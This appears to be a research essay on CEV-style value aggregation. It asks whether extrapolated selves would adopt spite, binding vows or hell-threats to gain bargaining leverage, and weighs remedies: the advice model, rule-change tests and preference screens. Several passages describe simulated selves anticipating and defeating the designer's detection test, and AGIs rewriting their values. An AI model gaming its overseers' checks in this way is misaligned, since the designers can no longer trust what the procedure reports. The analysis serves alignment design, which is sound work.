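change in true payoff = effect of the player's own altered action + effect of the rival's altered action

A player without any disposition already chooses the action that maximizes its true payoff, so a tiny change in that action barely lowers the payoff. The effect of the rival's response need not be negligible. If that response helps the player, a slight disposition raises the player's true payoff, and if it hurts, a slight disposition in the opposite direction does.

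For example, suppose that two firms sell the same good, production is free, and the price is 1 minus their combined output. If both owners care only about profit, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now suppose that one owner comes to dislike the rival's profit as much as they like their own. This owner's best output is 1/2, whatever the rival does. The rival sees this and cuts its output to 1/4. The price is then 1/4, so the spiteful owner earns 1/8, more than before, while the rival earns only 1/16. If both owners become spiteful, each produces 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

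The spiteful owner gains only because the rival sees the spite and changes its output. If the rival cannot see the spite, it goes on producing 1/3, the price is 1/6, and the spiteful owner earns 1/12, which is less than an owner without spite would get.

Heifetz and colleagues studied evolution, in which more successful types multiply and nobody chooses a disposition. An extrapolated self with control over its values would not need to wait for selection, because it could work out which disposition would benefit it and adopt that one. Heifetz and colleagues also note that their result implies that players can generally gain by hiring delegates whose preferences differ from their own. Both Parliamentarian CEV and Wei Dai's scheme give each person a delegate. A self that can alter its values is in effect choosing its delegate's preferences, and the theorem suggests that copying its own exactly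 is rarely best.

The theorem does not show that the best choice is nasty. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), derives a formula for the direction in which preferences shift. Applied to altruism and spite between two similar players, the formula implies that spite benefits a player when pushing harder makes the other back off, as with the two firms, and that altruism does when each player tends to match the other's moves. Dividing a fixed sum resembles the firms' case, since the best reply to a high demand is a low one. But the general theorem covers small changes in games where actions vary smoothly, and an extreme stance is a large change in a game where a slightly higher demand can suddenly destroy the deal.

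The outcome also depends heavily on whether people can see one another's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues report that the economists Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a population whose preferences are visible can be stable only if its behaviour is efficient. If preferences are hidden, stability instead requires a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could get a higher true payoff by acting differently alone. Hidden preferences don't affect how others act, so behaviour returns to what ordinary self-interest would produce. Imperfect visibility may be enough to prevent this, since in one example from Heifetz and colleagues, preferences still did not converge on true payoffs when players observed them with some error.

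The finding about visible preferences is somewhat reassuring, because a population whose members kept wrecking one another's deals would be inefficient and therefore unstable. But evolution can replace such people over many generations with others who get on better, while extrapolated selves who settle everything in one vote would have to foresee the problem and avoid it on the first attempt.

### Why an altruist might do it, and how

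Even unselfish values can make an extreme stance worthwhile. Suppose 1 per cent of humanity want as much of the future as possible devoted to relieving the suffering of wild animals. To them, a future wholly devoted to this is worth 1, a future that ignores it is worth 0, and a hell is worth −100, because they would find it as dreadful as anyone else would. If a lottery decides the outcome when negotiation fails, they can expect about 1 per cent of the resources without making threats. Now suppose they bind themselves to create hell if they win the lottery, unless the others agree to give them half the resources.

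If the others agree, the result is worth 0.5 to the altruists. If talks fail, they have a 1 per cent chance of winning and having to create a hell they abhor, which makes failure worth −1 on average. With a probability q of failure, the threat is worth

0.5(1 − q) − q

This is more than the 0.01 they would otherwise get as long as q is below about 33 per cent. Compassionate people who judged only by expected results could therefore accept a considerable risk of having to commit an atrocity.

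Altruists may have a stronger motive than egoists to adopt extreme stances. One person can enjoy only so much wealth, but twice the resources might help twice as many animals. Altruists might also want a deterrent against fanatics, much like the agent in Omohundro's example. The argument fails for people whose existing values forbid such threats whatever the benefit, because adopting an extreme stance would not be an improvement by those values.

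The altruists in this example bound themselves to create hell without coming to want it. Learning to want it would be a worse way to gain leverage, because a new desire affects every choice, not only the one it was meant to influence. In the division problem, for example, A won 0.8 of the resource under the Nash rule by being spiteful. If A could later give up 0.2 to destroy B's 0.2, A would do it, even though by A's original values this would waste a quarter of the winnings.

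New values can also lead to further changes that the original self would have rejected. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that wants only paperclips and allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks. To create trust, both come to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their new values, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first AGI accepted each change voluntarily and ended up hating paperclips. It could have protected itself by making sure, at the first change, that it would never accept another that was bad for paperclips. But an ally would trust its fondness for thumbtacks less if the AGI could easily erase it.

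A permanent disposition can also stop being useful. In Parfit's example, a man on a desert island has made himself ignore all threats, to avoid becoming the slave of a companion who owns a bomb. The companion forgets that the man ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the man would soon be free if he gave way. The disposition made sense when he acquired it, but it would now be better to lose it.

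A conditional precommitment avoids much of this drawback. A could commit to refusing any share below 0.6 and otherwise act as before. The commitment would apply only to this bargain and could lapse afterward. If the others met the demand, A would never have to carry out the refusal and could still use its winnings for its original goals. A self that wanted to protect its goals would therefore prefer a precommitment whenever one would work.

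Whether an extreme commitment would gain a self leverage depends on the rule for combining the selves' preferences. Delegates in a negotiation can respond to a binding vow as readily as to a hatred. A vow also affects the outcome under the Nash rule, though less strongly. An AI that adds up utilities would ignore a vow, because it leaves everyone's utilities unchanged. Under that rule, a self that wanted more influence would have to change what it wanted.

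## The case that a sound extrapolation would leave such stances out

The AI consults an extrapolated self to learn what a living person cares about. The argument that extrapolated selves would adopt extreme stances assumes that each self acts like a player looking for the best move, and such a move is poor evidence of what the person cares about. A designer could object that a sound extrapolation would never include such a move as one of the person's wishes. People who had become more like the people they wish to be might also refuse to extort others, even when they would gain from it. If some selves did adopt extreme stances, the AI might be able to spot and ignore those that would disappear once the rule stopped rewarding them.

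### Values and moves

An essay by crazy88 and a co-author compares CEV with philosophical theories that define a person's good as what an ideal version of that person would advise. Yudkowsky described CEV's basic method in a comment on the essay. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts a person's decisions, and separates the values in the model from the beliefs. If someone is about to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water, the AI replaces their beliefs in the model with its own, runs the model again and finds that they want water.

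In the bleach case, the AI could rerun the person's decision process or just look up their values and work out how to serve them, and either would do equally well. In a bargain, the two methods can give very different results. If the AI reruns the whole decision process with full knowledge of the aggregation rule, it gets a decision about how to bargain, and the best decision may be to adopt a threat. If it takes only the values, no one makes that decision. Before his winter with the old letters, Paul wants money from the house and would also like to stay on speaking terms with his sister. Nothing in those values implies that he would rather lose the house than see Nora get half.

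In the discussion of Wei Dai's 2010 scheme, one commenter wanted to remove bargaining from the aggregation stage too. The commenter argued that letting AIs with fixed values fight out their disagreements is not the best way to merge those values, just as letting humanity carry on as it is would not be the best way to preserve human values. A procedure could instead merge people's preferences directly and ignore each party's bargaining power. Someone else asked how this would divide a pie between two people who each want all of it. The first commenter answered that an abstract procedure has more ways to settle a conflict than a negotiation does, so its best result will be better by whatever standard one uses.

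The procedure's best result will be no worse than a negotiation's, because the procedure could always copy what the negotiation would have produced. But someone has to choose the standard for judging which result is best, and the discussion of how to choose it became circular, because finding out how people would want to combine their preferences already requires a way of combining them. Wei Dai agreed that bargaining was probably not the best method, but thought it was better than earlier proposals and might be a clue to the real solution.

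Direct merging would make vows useless, but it would not stop people from gaining by rewriting their values. Adding up utilities is a form of direct merging, and Ann gained influence under it without bargaining with anyone. Any procedure that gives people more of what they want has to respond to their values, so it can ignore a rewritten value only if it uses the values people held before the change.

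Even one person's values may need merging. The philosopher David Sobel objected to ideal-adviser theories on the grounds that a person's outlook changes over time, so each person would have many ideal versions whose advice might conflict. As a possible answer, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament of versions of the same person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. The bargaining problem would then recur within a single person. For example, a version of Paul who likes the countryside could come to find city life unbearable, and so win concessions from a version who likes the city.

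### Wants that idealization creates

Philosophers call it the conditional fallacy to infer a person's values from a self that the idealization has changed. Robert Shope identified the fallacy in 1978. It affects theories that explain what a thing is like by what would happen to it in imagined circumstances, because those circumstances may change the thing. Jussi Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* gives the example of a shy chameleon that blushes red whenever people look at it. If "red" means "would look red to normal observers in good light", the chameleon counts as red even while it sits green and unobserved on a leaf.

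An extreme stance adopted for leverage fits this pattern. To find out what Paul wants, the AI creates a self that knows the aggregation rule, can alter its own desires and has a share of the future at stake. The living Paul has never been in that position. If the self comes to hate Nora, the position produced the hatred, just as being watched turns the chameleon red. None of the philosophers discussed here applied the fallacy to bargaining leverage, but the application is straightforward.

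The usual remedy is to ask the ideal self for advice. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has complete information and reasons flawlessly about how to achieve his ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ found himself in A's situation. He sets aside what A+ wants for himself, because A+ has different needs. For example, A+ has no wish to learn anything, since he already knows everything. Railton illustrates the approach with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

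Michael Smith later called this the advice model, and contrasted it with an example model, on which people should do whatever their ideal selves would do. In *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, Nicholas Southwood retells the standard case of a squash player, here named Alma, who is such a bad loser that she cannot shake a victorious opponent's hand without punching them in the face. An ideal Alma would have no such temper and want to shake hands, so on the example model the real Alma should do so too. On the advice model, the real Alma should go and cool off, because the ideal Alma knows what she is like and would want her to do that.

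On this model, the AI should ask Paul's ideal self what it wants for the actual Paul, who has to live with the result and with his sister, rather than what it wants as a party to a negotiation. The ideal self does not need a hatred to say what it wants for Paul.

But advice can also be strategic. A lawyer who wants nothing for herself may drive a harder bargain than her client would because she is looking after the client. If Paul's ideal self knows that the AI will feed the self's advice into a bargaining rule, its concern for Paul gives it a reason to advise whatever wins him the most. The AI would detect a lie, but the ideal self could change its mind about what would be good for Paul and then give its advice sincerely.

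Railton's wording would make the problem worse, because he asks what A+ would want A *to want*. The wording is harmless in Lonnie's case, since his desire for clear fluids is useful only because it leads him to drink them. But an AI that reads desires can reward Paul for having a desire, even if he never acts on it. Under the Nash rule, he would get four fifths of the house if he resented Nora's share enough, so an ideal self who cared only about his income would want him to resent it. It would be safer to ask only what should happen to Paul.

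Railton knew that his method could distort its own results. He wrote in a footnote that A+ might be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when considering what he would want in A's place, and that giving people the necessary information "may perturb his psychology". A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), gives an extreme example. Suppose A wants above all never to become stupider than he was, and would rather die. A+ shares this desire. He imagines being in A's position as a terrible decline, so he would want to die, although A has not declined at all. The post's solutions include keeping A's desire tied to A's actual abilities throughout, and asking A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is A and always has been. In a bargain, the second solution would come close to deliberately removing the self's strategic thoughts.

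An AI cannot throw out every change of desire, because extrapolation is partly meant to capture moral growth. In the comments on the post, one reader suggested allowing any change that follows naturally from learning more. The blogger wanted the change to be a rational response to what the person learned. If learning all the facts about snails made people want to count blades of grass, this would reveal a quirk of human psychology and would not make counting grass worthwhile.

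The self that learns to hate is harder to dismiss than the grass-counter, since it has an excellent reason to acquire its new desire. But that reason concerns what the hatred will win, not Nora herself. A designer could therefore count a change of desire only if it came from learning something about the object of the desire. Under this test, hatred would count if it came from discovering that Nora had stolen from their mother, but not if it came from discovering that the rule rewards resentment. Mixed cases would be difficult. For example, the slights in Paul's old letters really happened, but he looked for them because of what resentment could win him. In such a case, an ideal self would at least have to read the kind letters as well.

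The advice model can also concede too much to the world as it is. Southwood calls this the concessional fallacy, and illustrates it with a version of the model in which ideal people agree on principles for actual people. Suppose the affluent ought to give a certain share of their income to people in dire need, but hardly any of them do. Ideal people who take this into account might settle for a smaller share, which would then wrongly count as enough. Similarly, if most heirs hold out for three quarters, an adviser who takes this for granted may tell Paul to hold out as well. Southwood replies that the ideal people should ask what the affluent would do after agreeing to the principle, not what they do now. If heirs would keep an agreement to stop holding out, an adviser need not take their current behavior for granted.

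### Whether better people would extort

A person might see that extortion would benefit them and still refuse because they do not want to be an extortionist. CEV's conditions about becoming better people and growing up together allow for such refusals. The order of the questions also matters. In Yudkowsky's 2004 design, the AI asks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it asks what kind of AI his volition wants. If Paul answers the first question before he learns what his resentment could gain him, he will probably say he does not want it included.

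A designer could also make good conduct part of the definition of an ideal person. In Southwood's theory of morality, an act is wrong if people would agree to forbid it after a perfectly rational discussion, in which everyone is sincere, open to persuasion and willing to rethink their own attitudes. Suikkanen points out that, by definition, nobody in such a discussion would settle a disagreement by coercion. Extrapolated selves defined this way would not extort one another either.

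Suikkanen thinks the definition has the strange consequence that people who never coerce anyone might not adopt a rule against coercion, because they would gain nothing from it, although actual people badly need one. By the same reasoning, selves too good to extort might choose a successor AI that did little to protect living people from extortion. Southwood replies that good people might still want the rule, either to make it less likely that they would ever be tempted or to express what they value. A self that is good by definition also may not faithfully represent a person who is not good.

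If the designer leaves character to the extrapolation, the result depends heavily on how most people would turn out. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice. The others might then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, because the voters would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility". He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but admitted that his intuition was worthless as evidence.

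The recent LessWrong essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* is more optimistic. It argues that most people, including most dictators, have friends, a sense of beauty and mostly ordinary concerns, and would use a future under their control to create a world full of flourishing people. It says that even someone who wanted to torture an enemy forever would do far more good than harm, unless he also wanted to create trillions of new victims. In the discussion, the essay's author was more than 90 per cent confident that Putin's case would turn out well.

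Several commenters disagreed. One thought that plenty of people enjoy having power over others for its own sake, and rated a future under Putin's control as worse than extinction. The same commenter added that a religious zealot might still want some people to suffer in hell after ceasing to believe in the God who was supposed to send them there. Another reported knowing many winners of scholarships for "leadership potential" who enjoy crushing other people's wills. One reply pointed out that people might reliably give up cruelty on reflection even if it is a normal part of human nature, though neither side had data on what people would give up.

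The optimistic essay's main argument also works less well for a group of bargainers than for a single ruler. It attributes much of the evil that dictators do to the demands of staying in power, such as paying off cronies and crushing rivals, and asks what Putin would do without those demands. A delegate in Parliamentarian CEV would still face them, because it has billions of rivals and its share of the future depends on how it deals with them. If ordinary people do terrible things when their position rewards it, a bargaining rule that rewards threats could bring out the same behaviour.

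Arbital's fallback for the case in which most people turn out to be "selfish bastards" has a similar gap. The AI would extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person that would not care about others if it had unchecked power. The altruists who threatened to create hell for the sake of wild animals might well pass this filter, because with unchecked power they would have no need to threaten anyone. Making them kinder might even strengthen their motive for making threats, since they would care more about the animals.

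Better reasoning might exclude some threats that better character does not. As MacIntosh (2022) explains, Gauthier's 1984 theory supposedly made it rational to carry out both promises to cooperate and threats to retaliate, while his 1994 theory covers only the promises. If the later theory is right, a perfectly rational self could not commit itself to a threat just by intending to carry it out. But it could still change its values so that it wanted to carry out the threat.

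Even if improved character stopped nearly everyone from extorting, a few exceptions could do a lot of damage. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of people would never extort, and that the rest adopt the stance "hell unless we get what we ask for". If hell is worth −100 to everyone else, they could claim about a tenth of the future from a lottery baseline, by the formula p(1 + H) with p = 0.001 and H = 100. Under a Nash rule that gives every person a veto, a single holdout could do such damage.

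### Asking whether a stance would survive a change of rule

If some selves do adopt extreme stances, the AI could try to identify which are tactical by changing the decision rule. A tactical stance should disappear under a rule that doesn't reward it, while a genuine one should remain. A lottery without negotiation would suit this test because it is strategy-proof.

Suppose Paul's extrapolated self has signed a contract that stops him from accepting less than three quarters of the house, and that without a deal he and Nora would both get nothing. Under the Nash rule, the contract wins him three quarters. The AI asks what he would do if a coin toss chose which of them could decide what happens to the house. He would have no reason to sign anything, and he would not mind Nora having a share. Because the stance disappears in that case, the AI ignores the contract and gives each of them half.

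The Paul who nursed their mother for ten years would answer differently. He would still think he was due three quarters, and would still rather see the house wasted than take less. The test correctly leaves his conviction in place. Under the Nash rule he would then get seven eighths, his three quarters plus half of the rest, so even a genuine stance can win its holder more than he believes he deserves.

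Suppose the extrapolated self of the Paul who spent the winter with the letters has made its resentment of Nora's share irreversible. The AI asks what this self would want if a coin toss decided the matter. The self would hope to win so that it could leave Nora with nothing, and it would be miserable if she won. Its resentment persists under the new rule and so passes as genuine, although the self adopted it for leverage.

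The AI might look for some fault in the hatred itself, whatever its origin. But it is unclear whether wanting something for its own sake can be irrational. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects the answer he gave in his 1994 book and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

For a more thorough test, the AI would start again from the living Paul, who has not changed, and tell the new extrapolated self from the beginning that a coin toss will decide. This self would have no use for resentment and would never start dwelling on the letters, so comparing the two selves would show that the bargaining rule had caused the hatred.

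If the living Paul had read about the rule and cultivated the hatred himself last winter, both selves would begin with it. The AI would then have to reconstruct the man he would have been if he had never heard of the rule. That may be possible when the change is only one winter old, but it would be much harder for someone raised to be resentful by parents who expected that resentment would be an advantage.

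The test can also misclassify a sincere stance as a tactical one. Nora might accept a third of the house from an impartial lottery but refuse the same third from a brother who is threatening her, even if refusing would gain her nothing. Her refusal depends on the rule because she objects to being threatened. The AI would therefore also have to find out why a stance disappeared.

A self that knows everything the AI knows would also know about the test. If the AI used only the simple version, a contract would fail and a permanent hatred would pass. The self would have a reason to choose the hatred, even though a limited precommitment would have done less damage to its original goals. The more thorough version is harder to defeat, but a self that suspected the coin toss was only a check might cultivate the hatred there too, accepting a worse result in the check to get a better one in the real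 bargain.

### Which selves each argument covers

How well the three arguments work depends on who holds the stance and when they acquired it.

| Who holds the extreme stance | Serving the living person's values | Improved character | Change of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extrapolated self bound by a vow | Leaves the stance out | Prevents it if the person would refuse to extort | Detects it |
| An extrapolated self that has rewritten its values | Leaves it out if the AI uses the values from before the change | Prevents it if the person would refuse to make the change | Detects it only by starting again from the living person |
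| A living person who rewrote their values in advance | Keeps it | Removes it only if the person would want to lose it | Detects it only by reconstructing the person's past |
| A sincere fanatic | Keeps it | Removes it only if the person would want to lose it | Finds it genuine |

The objection that extrapolation should serve the living person's values is the most reliable of the three for anyone who has no extreme stance today, because it does not depend on that person's character. But it works only if the AI treats the extrapolated self as a source of information about the living person. Parliamentarian CEV treats that self as a party to a negotiation, so the objection does not protect that design from extreme commitments.

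## Whether screening present values removes the later incentive

A designer who does not trust extrapolation to leave out extreme stances could use input screening, in which the AI reads each living person's values, discards the spiteful or tactical ones, and extrapolates only from the rest. This would remove the resentment Paul built up last winter by rereading old letters. It is less clear that it would stop his extrapolated self from taking up the same resentment later.

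### The case for a screen

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, thought that social decisions should rest on people's preferences after two corrections. The first, which is close to extrapolation, replaces their actual preferences with the "true" ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. But Harsanyi accepted that a well-informed and careful person might still be cruel, so his second correction excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, while still counting the person's other preferences. He argued that utilitarians help people out of general goodwill, which cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite.

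*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) compares two kinds of filter. An output filter, such as a legal right, rules out certain decisions however many people want them. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. Goodin, a political philosopher, prefers input filters, partly because counting a wish to degrade people shows them disrespect, even if a right then blocks the result. Output filters also let the objectionable preference influence the choice among the remaining options. For example, a majority that is barred from expelling a minority can still vote to give it the worst schools.

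Goodin thinks people's own preferences can often justify the laundering. Many people wish they did not have some of their desires. People might also agree to give up their designs on others if everyone else did the same, which Goodin calls reciprocal forbearance. This idea suits bargaining because A and B get nothing when both adopt a threshold of 0.6, so both would do better under a screen that set both thresholds to 0.

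People also launder their own preferences when they take part in public decisions. Goodin cites evidence that voters reward politicians for a strong national economy rather than for improvements in their own finances. He argues that voters give up nothing by taking a moral stand, because one vote almost never decides an election. In Parliamentarian CEV, an imagined lottery gives every vote some apparent chance of deciding the outcome, so delegates have much more to gain from selfishness than ordinary voters do.

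A blunter screen selects people instead of values. Yudkowsky mentioned that if the first version of CEV failed, one could try extrapolating an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse people from "the 99% niceness bracket". Another proposal would extrapolate only Nobel Prize winners, excluding peace laureates. Its supporter expected them to be nicer than average and to disagree less, and thought the public would accept them as a fairly neutral choice. Critics replied that great science is poor evidence of good character, and that extrapolation makes everyone smarter anyway. Arbital argues against extrapolating only the people who contributed to the AI, mainly because this would be unfair to everyone else and give them a reason to oppose the project.

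### What a screen changes

The whole process can be written as

outcome = M(E(F(θ)))

Here θ stands for everyone's present values, F for the screen, E for extrapolation and M for the aggregation rule. The AI first screens the values, then extrapolates the people who hold them, and then applies the aggregation rule to the result.

If E only gave people more facts and more time to think, removing a tactical stance at the start would usually keep it out of the bargain. But the case for expecting extreme stances assumes that E also depends on M, because the extrapolated self learns the rule and changes itself to do well under it. The incentive then comes from E and M, and F changes only the values the self starts with.

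Suppose A has, for tactical reasons, cultivated a threshold of 0.6, the highest A can manage, while B stays at 0. As before, the Nash split gives A a share of 0.8. The screen resets A's threshold to 0.

| | A's threshold before extrapolation | A's threshold after extrapolation | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No screen, self does not respond to the rule** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Screen, self does not respond to the rule** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
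| **No screen, self responds to the rule** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Screen, self responds to the rule** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the screened self starts with a threshold of 0, sees that a threshold of 0.6 would raise its share from 0.5 to 0.8, and adopts 0.6 again. If B's self does the same, they both get nothing, whether or not the AI screened their values.

A screen can still improve the outcome by changing what people want leverage for. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes fanatics who want the AI to torture heretics. If the screen removed that wish, they would want ordinary things and would no longer demand that anyone be tortured as part of a deal. But ordinary selves who made up 1 per cent of humanity could still claim the whole future from a lottery baseline by threatening to create hell. That threat would be as terrible as before, and it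 could still go wrong.

Selecting people also has the drawback of giving a holdout more leverage, because each person in a smaller group has a better chance of winning the lottery. By the formula p(1 + H), with a hell worth −100, one holdout among eight billion people could claim about one part in 80 million of the future. A holdout among 1,000 people could claim a tenth, and one among 100 could claim everything.

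Suppose again that one person in a thousand would extort the others, and that the rest lose about a tenth of the future if the AI extrapolates everyone. If it instead extrapolates 100 people chosen at random, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one is an extortionist and can claim everything, so the expected loss is still about a tenth of the future.

Choosing the 100 for their niceness helps only if people who are nice today tend to show restraint after extrapolation. The example of the altruists who threatened hell for the sake of wild animals suggests that they may not.

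### When a screen would be enough

A screen can keep extreme stances out if the remaining values give the self no use for more leverage. Suppose that Paul wants only a room for his piano and a sister who will speak to him. Half the house gives him both, so he would gain nothing from a larger share, and a quarrel would leave him worse off. A scruple against extortion would have the same effect if it outweighed everything he could win.

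But many people want things that have no natural limit, such as longer lives, more for their descendants or less suffering in the world. A screen that removed all such wants would leave little worth extrapolating. Because a screen only removes values, it could preserve a scruple that someone already had but could not add one.

Screened values would also stay free of strategic commitments if E could not take M into account or act on it, for example because the self never learns the rule or cannot change or bind itself. One way to achieve this would be to reverse the last two steps. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* suggests that it would be better to construct humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolate it afterwards, though for a reason unrelated to leverage. It argues that people's ideals differ more than their everyday attitudes, so agreement becomes harder to find the further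 the AI extrapolates.

With the order reversed, the process becomes E(M(F(θ))), and no individual's extrapolated self takes part in a bargain. The screen would come immediately before the rule, so an extrapolated self could not restore a tactical stance that the screen had removed. But the rule would have to combine the wishes of people who are still ignorant and confused, and Fred, for example, would still ask for box A in the negotiation.

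The remaining exception is a rule that ignores the stance. For example, Cederborg suggested counting a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. A self would gain nothing by learning to hate Steve if the AI disregarded the hatred.

Harsanyi excluded malice from people's true preferences, so his screen comes after idealization. If a designer kept that order, the process would be M(F(E(θ))), and the exclusion would work in a similar way. It would remove both the resentment that the living Paul already had and any that his extrapolated self had acquired for leverage.

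But a self that knew about this later screen would look for a stance that could pass it. It might stop caring about Nora's share and come to feel that owning less than three fifths of the house was worse than owning none of it. That feeling involves no sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but it gives Paul the same threshold of 0.6 that spite did, so he would still get four fifths of the house.

### Honest people with strategic selves

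A system may be open to manipulation even if a designer checks it and finds that no living person could gain by presenting values other than their own. The revelation principle, a basic result in the design of auctions and voting systems, shows why.

In economics, a mechanism is any set of rules that turns people's messages into an outcome. In a direct mechanism, the message is a statement of one's values, while in an indirect one it can be anything, such as a bid, a vote or a threat. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the Dutch auction as an example of an indirect mechanism. The price starts high and falls until someone agrees to pay it.

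Suppose there are two bidders, and each knows only that the item's value to the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each waits until the price falls to half of what the item is worth to them. If it is worth 80 to Ann, she stops the auction at 40. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting the item and gains 40 if she does, so her expected gain is 32. Stopping at 30 or 50 would reduce it to 30. Ann therefore does best to act as though the item were worth less to her than it is.

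Now suppose the auctioneer offers the bidders a machine that does the waiting for them. Each bidder tells it what the item is worth to them, and it stops the auction at half that figure. Ann now does best to tell the truth, because the machine already uses the best strategy for her. If she said 60, it would stop the auction at 30, and her expected gain would fall to 30. The winner and the price are the same as before.

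The revelation principle generalizes this. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, we can build a new mechanism in which people report their values and the mechanism applies the equilibrium strategies for those values. If someone could gain by lying in the new mechanism, they could have gained by using a different strategy in the old one, which is impossible in equilibrium. So honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it produces the same outcome as the old one.

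According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several researchers then independently extended it to cases in which people are uncertain about one another, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form. Economists usually use direct mechanisms to work out the best achievable result, not to describe real institutions. They then look for a more realistic procedure that produces that result.

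An AI that extrapolates people could be such a machine. Paul would hand over his honest values, including his wish to stay on friendly terms with Nora. His extrapolated self would work out the best strategy and adopt the resentment for him, so he would have no reason to spend the winter with the letters. Every living person might then present honest and harmless values and still get the outcome that a contest of threats would have produced.

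The living person may have a reason to change their values before the AI reads them, and the extrapolated self may have a reason to change its values after it learns the rule. Screening before extrapolation can affect only the first kind of change. If the extrapolated self plays the person's best strategy anyway, the living person may have no reason to change their values beforehand, and so there may be no incentive for the screen to counter.

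However, the living person's incentive can remain in some designs. Ann's machine bases its strategy on Ann's value alone, but extrapolated selves who could see one another's starting values would adapt to them. If Paul had permanently made himself unwilling to accept less than 0.9, Nora's self would do best to choose a threshold of 0.1, and Paul would get nine tenths of the house. Resetting his threshold to 0 would remove this advantage, although both selves could still choose new thresholds afterwards.

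A person might also distrust their extrapolated self. A believer who expected to lose their faith after learning more would have a reason to entrench it before the AI measured people's values, whatever the aggregation rule. Some manipulation also doesn't require changing anyone's values. If a very selfish man could upload his mind and make a trillion copies before the AI counted humanity, the copies would outnumber everyone else, and a screen for malice might not exclude them.

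Screening is more useful if the designer also prevents extrapolated selves from responding to the rule. Paul's extrapolated self would then no longer adopt the resentment for him, so he would again have a reason to cultivate it himself before the AI read his mind. The screen's task would be to remove that resentment.

### What a screen costs

A screen that removes tactical stances may also remove sincere ones. If it were based only on what people want now, it would probably remove the conviction of the Paul who nursed their mother. He would then get half the house, or less if only Nora's extrapolated self responded to the rule.

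The result could be worse for Nora if his extrapolated self also responded to the rule. The screen would have removed his sincere conviction that he was due three quarters, so that self would have no particular reason to stop there and might, as a tactic, adopt the highest threshold it thought Nora would accept.

Many moral convictions also look like extreme stances. An abolitionist who rejected every settlement that kept some people enslaved would be refusing any outcome short of a high demand, and a designer in 1800 might well have classified that as fanaticism. Yudkowsky warned that safeguards added to CEV could easily rule out something that made more sense than the programmer realised, and he expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also considered extrapolating compassion without hatred. He objected that the judgement that compassion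 is good and hatred bad already comes from people, as part of their wish to be better, so he preferred to let it emerge from the extrapolation.

Harsanyi admitted that he knew of no clear general test for which interests are legitimate, so his short list of antisocial preferences may be less safe than it seems. Resentment, for example, can be a response to a real injustice. Some economists would avoid judging motives by ignoring all preferences about other people, including kind ones. They argue that if the AI counted both Ann's happiness and Ben's wish for her to be happy, it would count her happiness twice. Ignoring these preferences would take away the altruists' motive for threatening hell on behalf of wild animals. But nobody's concern for the animals would count, so the AI would protect them only if it gave weight to their welfare directly.

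A screen also gives people an incentive to develop values that can pass it. Harsanyi himself thought a moral rule should be judged partly by how people would behave if they expected others to follow it, which is why he thought promises should nearly always be kept. By that standard, a designer should ask what people would do if they knew the AI would delete their resentment. Someone in Paul's position might try to turn his resentment of Nora into a passionate attachment to the house, and he would have as much reason to do this if his grievance were sincere as if it were tactical.

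The most damaging mistake would be to remove the convictions that protect people from extortion. Some people would never threaten anyone, whatever the gain. Others would rather lose everything than give in to a threat, like the version of Nora who would refuse a third of the house from a brother who was threatening her. Both attitudes are uncompromising, so a screen for uncompromising values might weaken them. More extrapolated selves would then be willing to make threats, and more would be willing to give in, which would strengthen the incentive to adopt an extreme stance.

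## Extrapolating people without their strategic considerations

Screening people's present values cannot stop an extrapolated self from adopting an extreme stance once it learns the aggregation rule. A designer could instead keep thoughts about the rule from shaping what each self wants during extrapolation. Arbital contains instructions of this kind, although they address a different problem.

### The three-stage process

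Most people might turn out to be selfish. Suppose 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would let people own artificial minds as slaves, and would enjoy it too much for a horrified minority to bargain them out of it. The people who built and funded the AI would regret having given everyone a say. But if they rewrote whatever they disliked in the result, they would be taking control of the future themselves. Arbital compares them to ancient Greeks who build such an AI and are horrified that the future it plans has no glorious deaths in battle.

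The proposed solution gives the contributors a veto and no other control:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out what they collectively want. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. This smaller group approves or rejects the result but cannot amend it. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any decision process that would not care about other people's wishes or welfare if it had unilateral power. The contributors vote on this fallback in the same way.
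3. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The exclusion in the fallback has an element of poetic justice, because anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally cannot reasonably complain when the contributors unilaterally leave them out.

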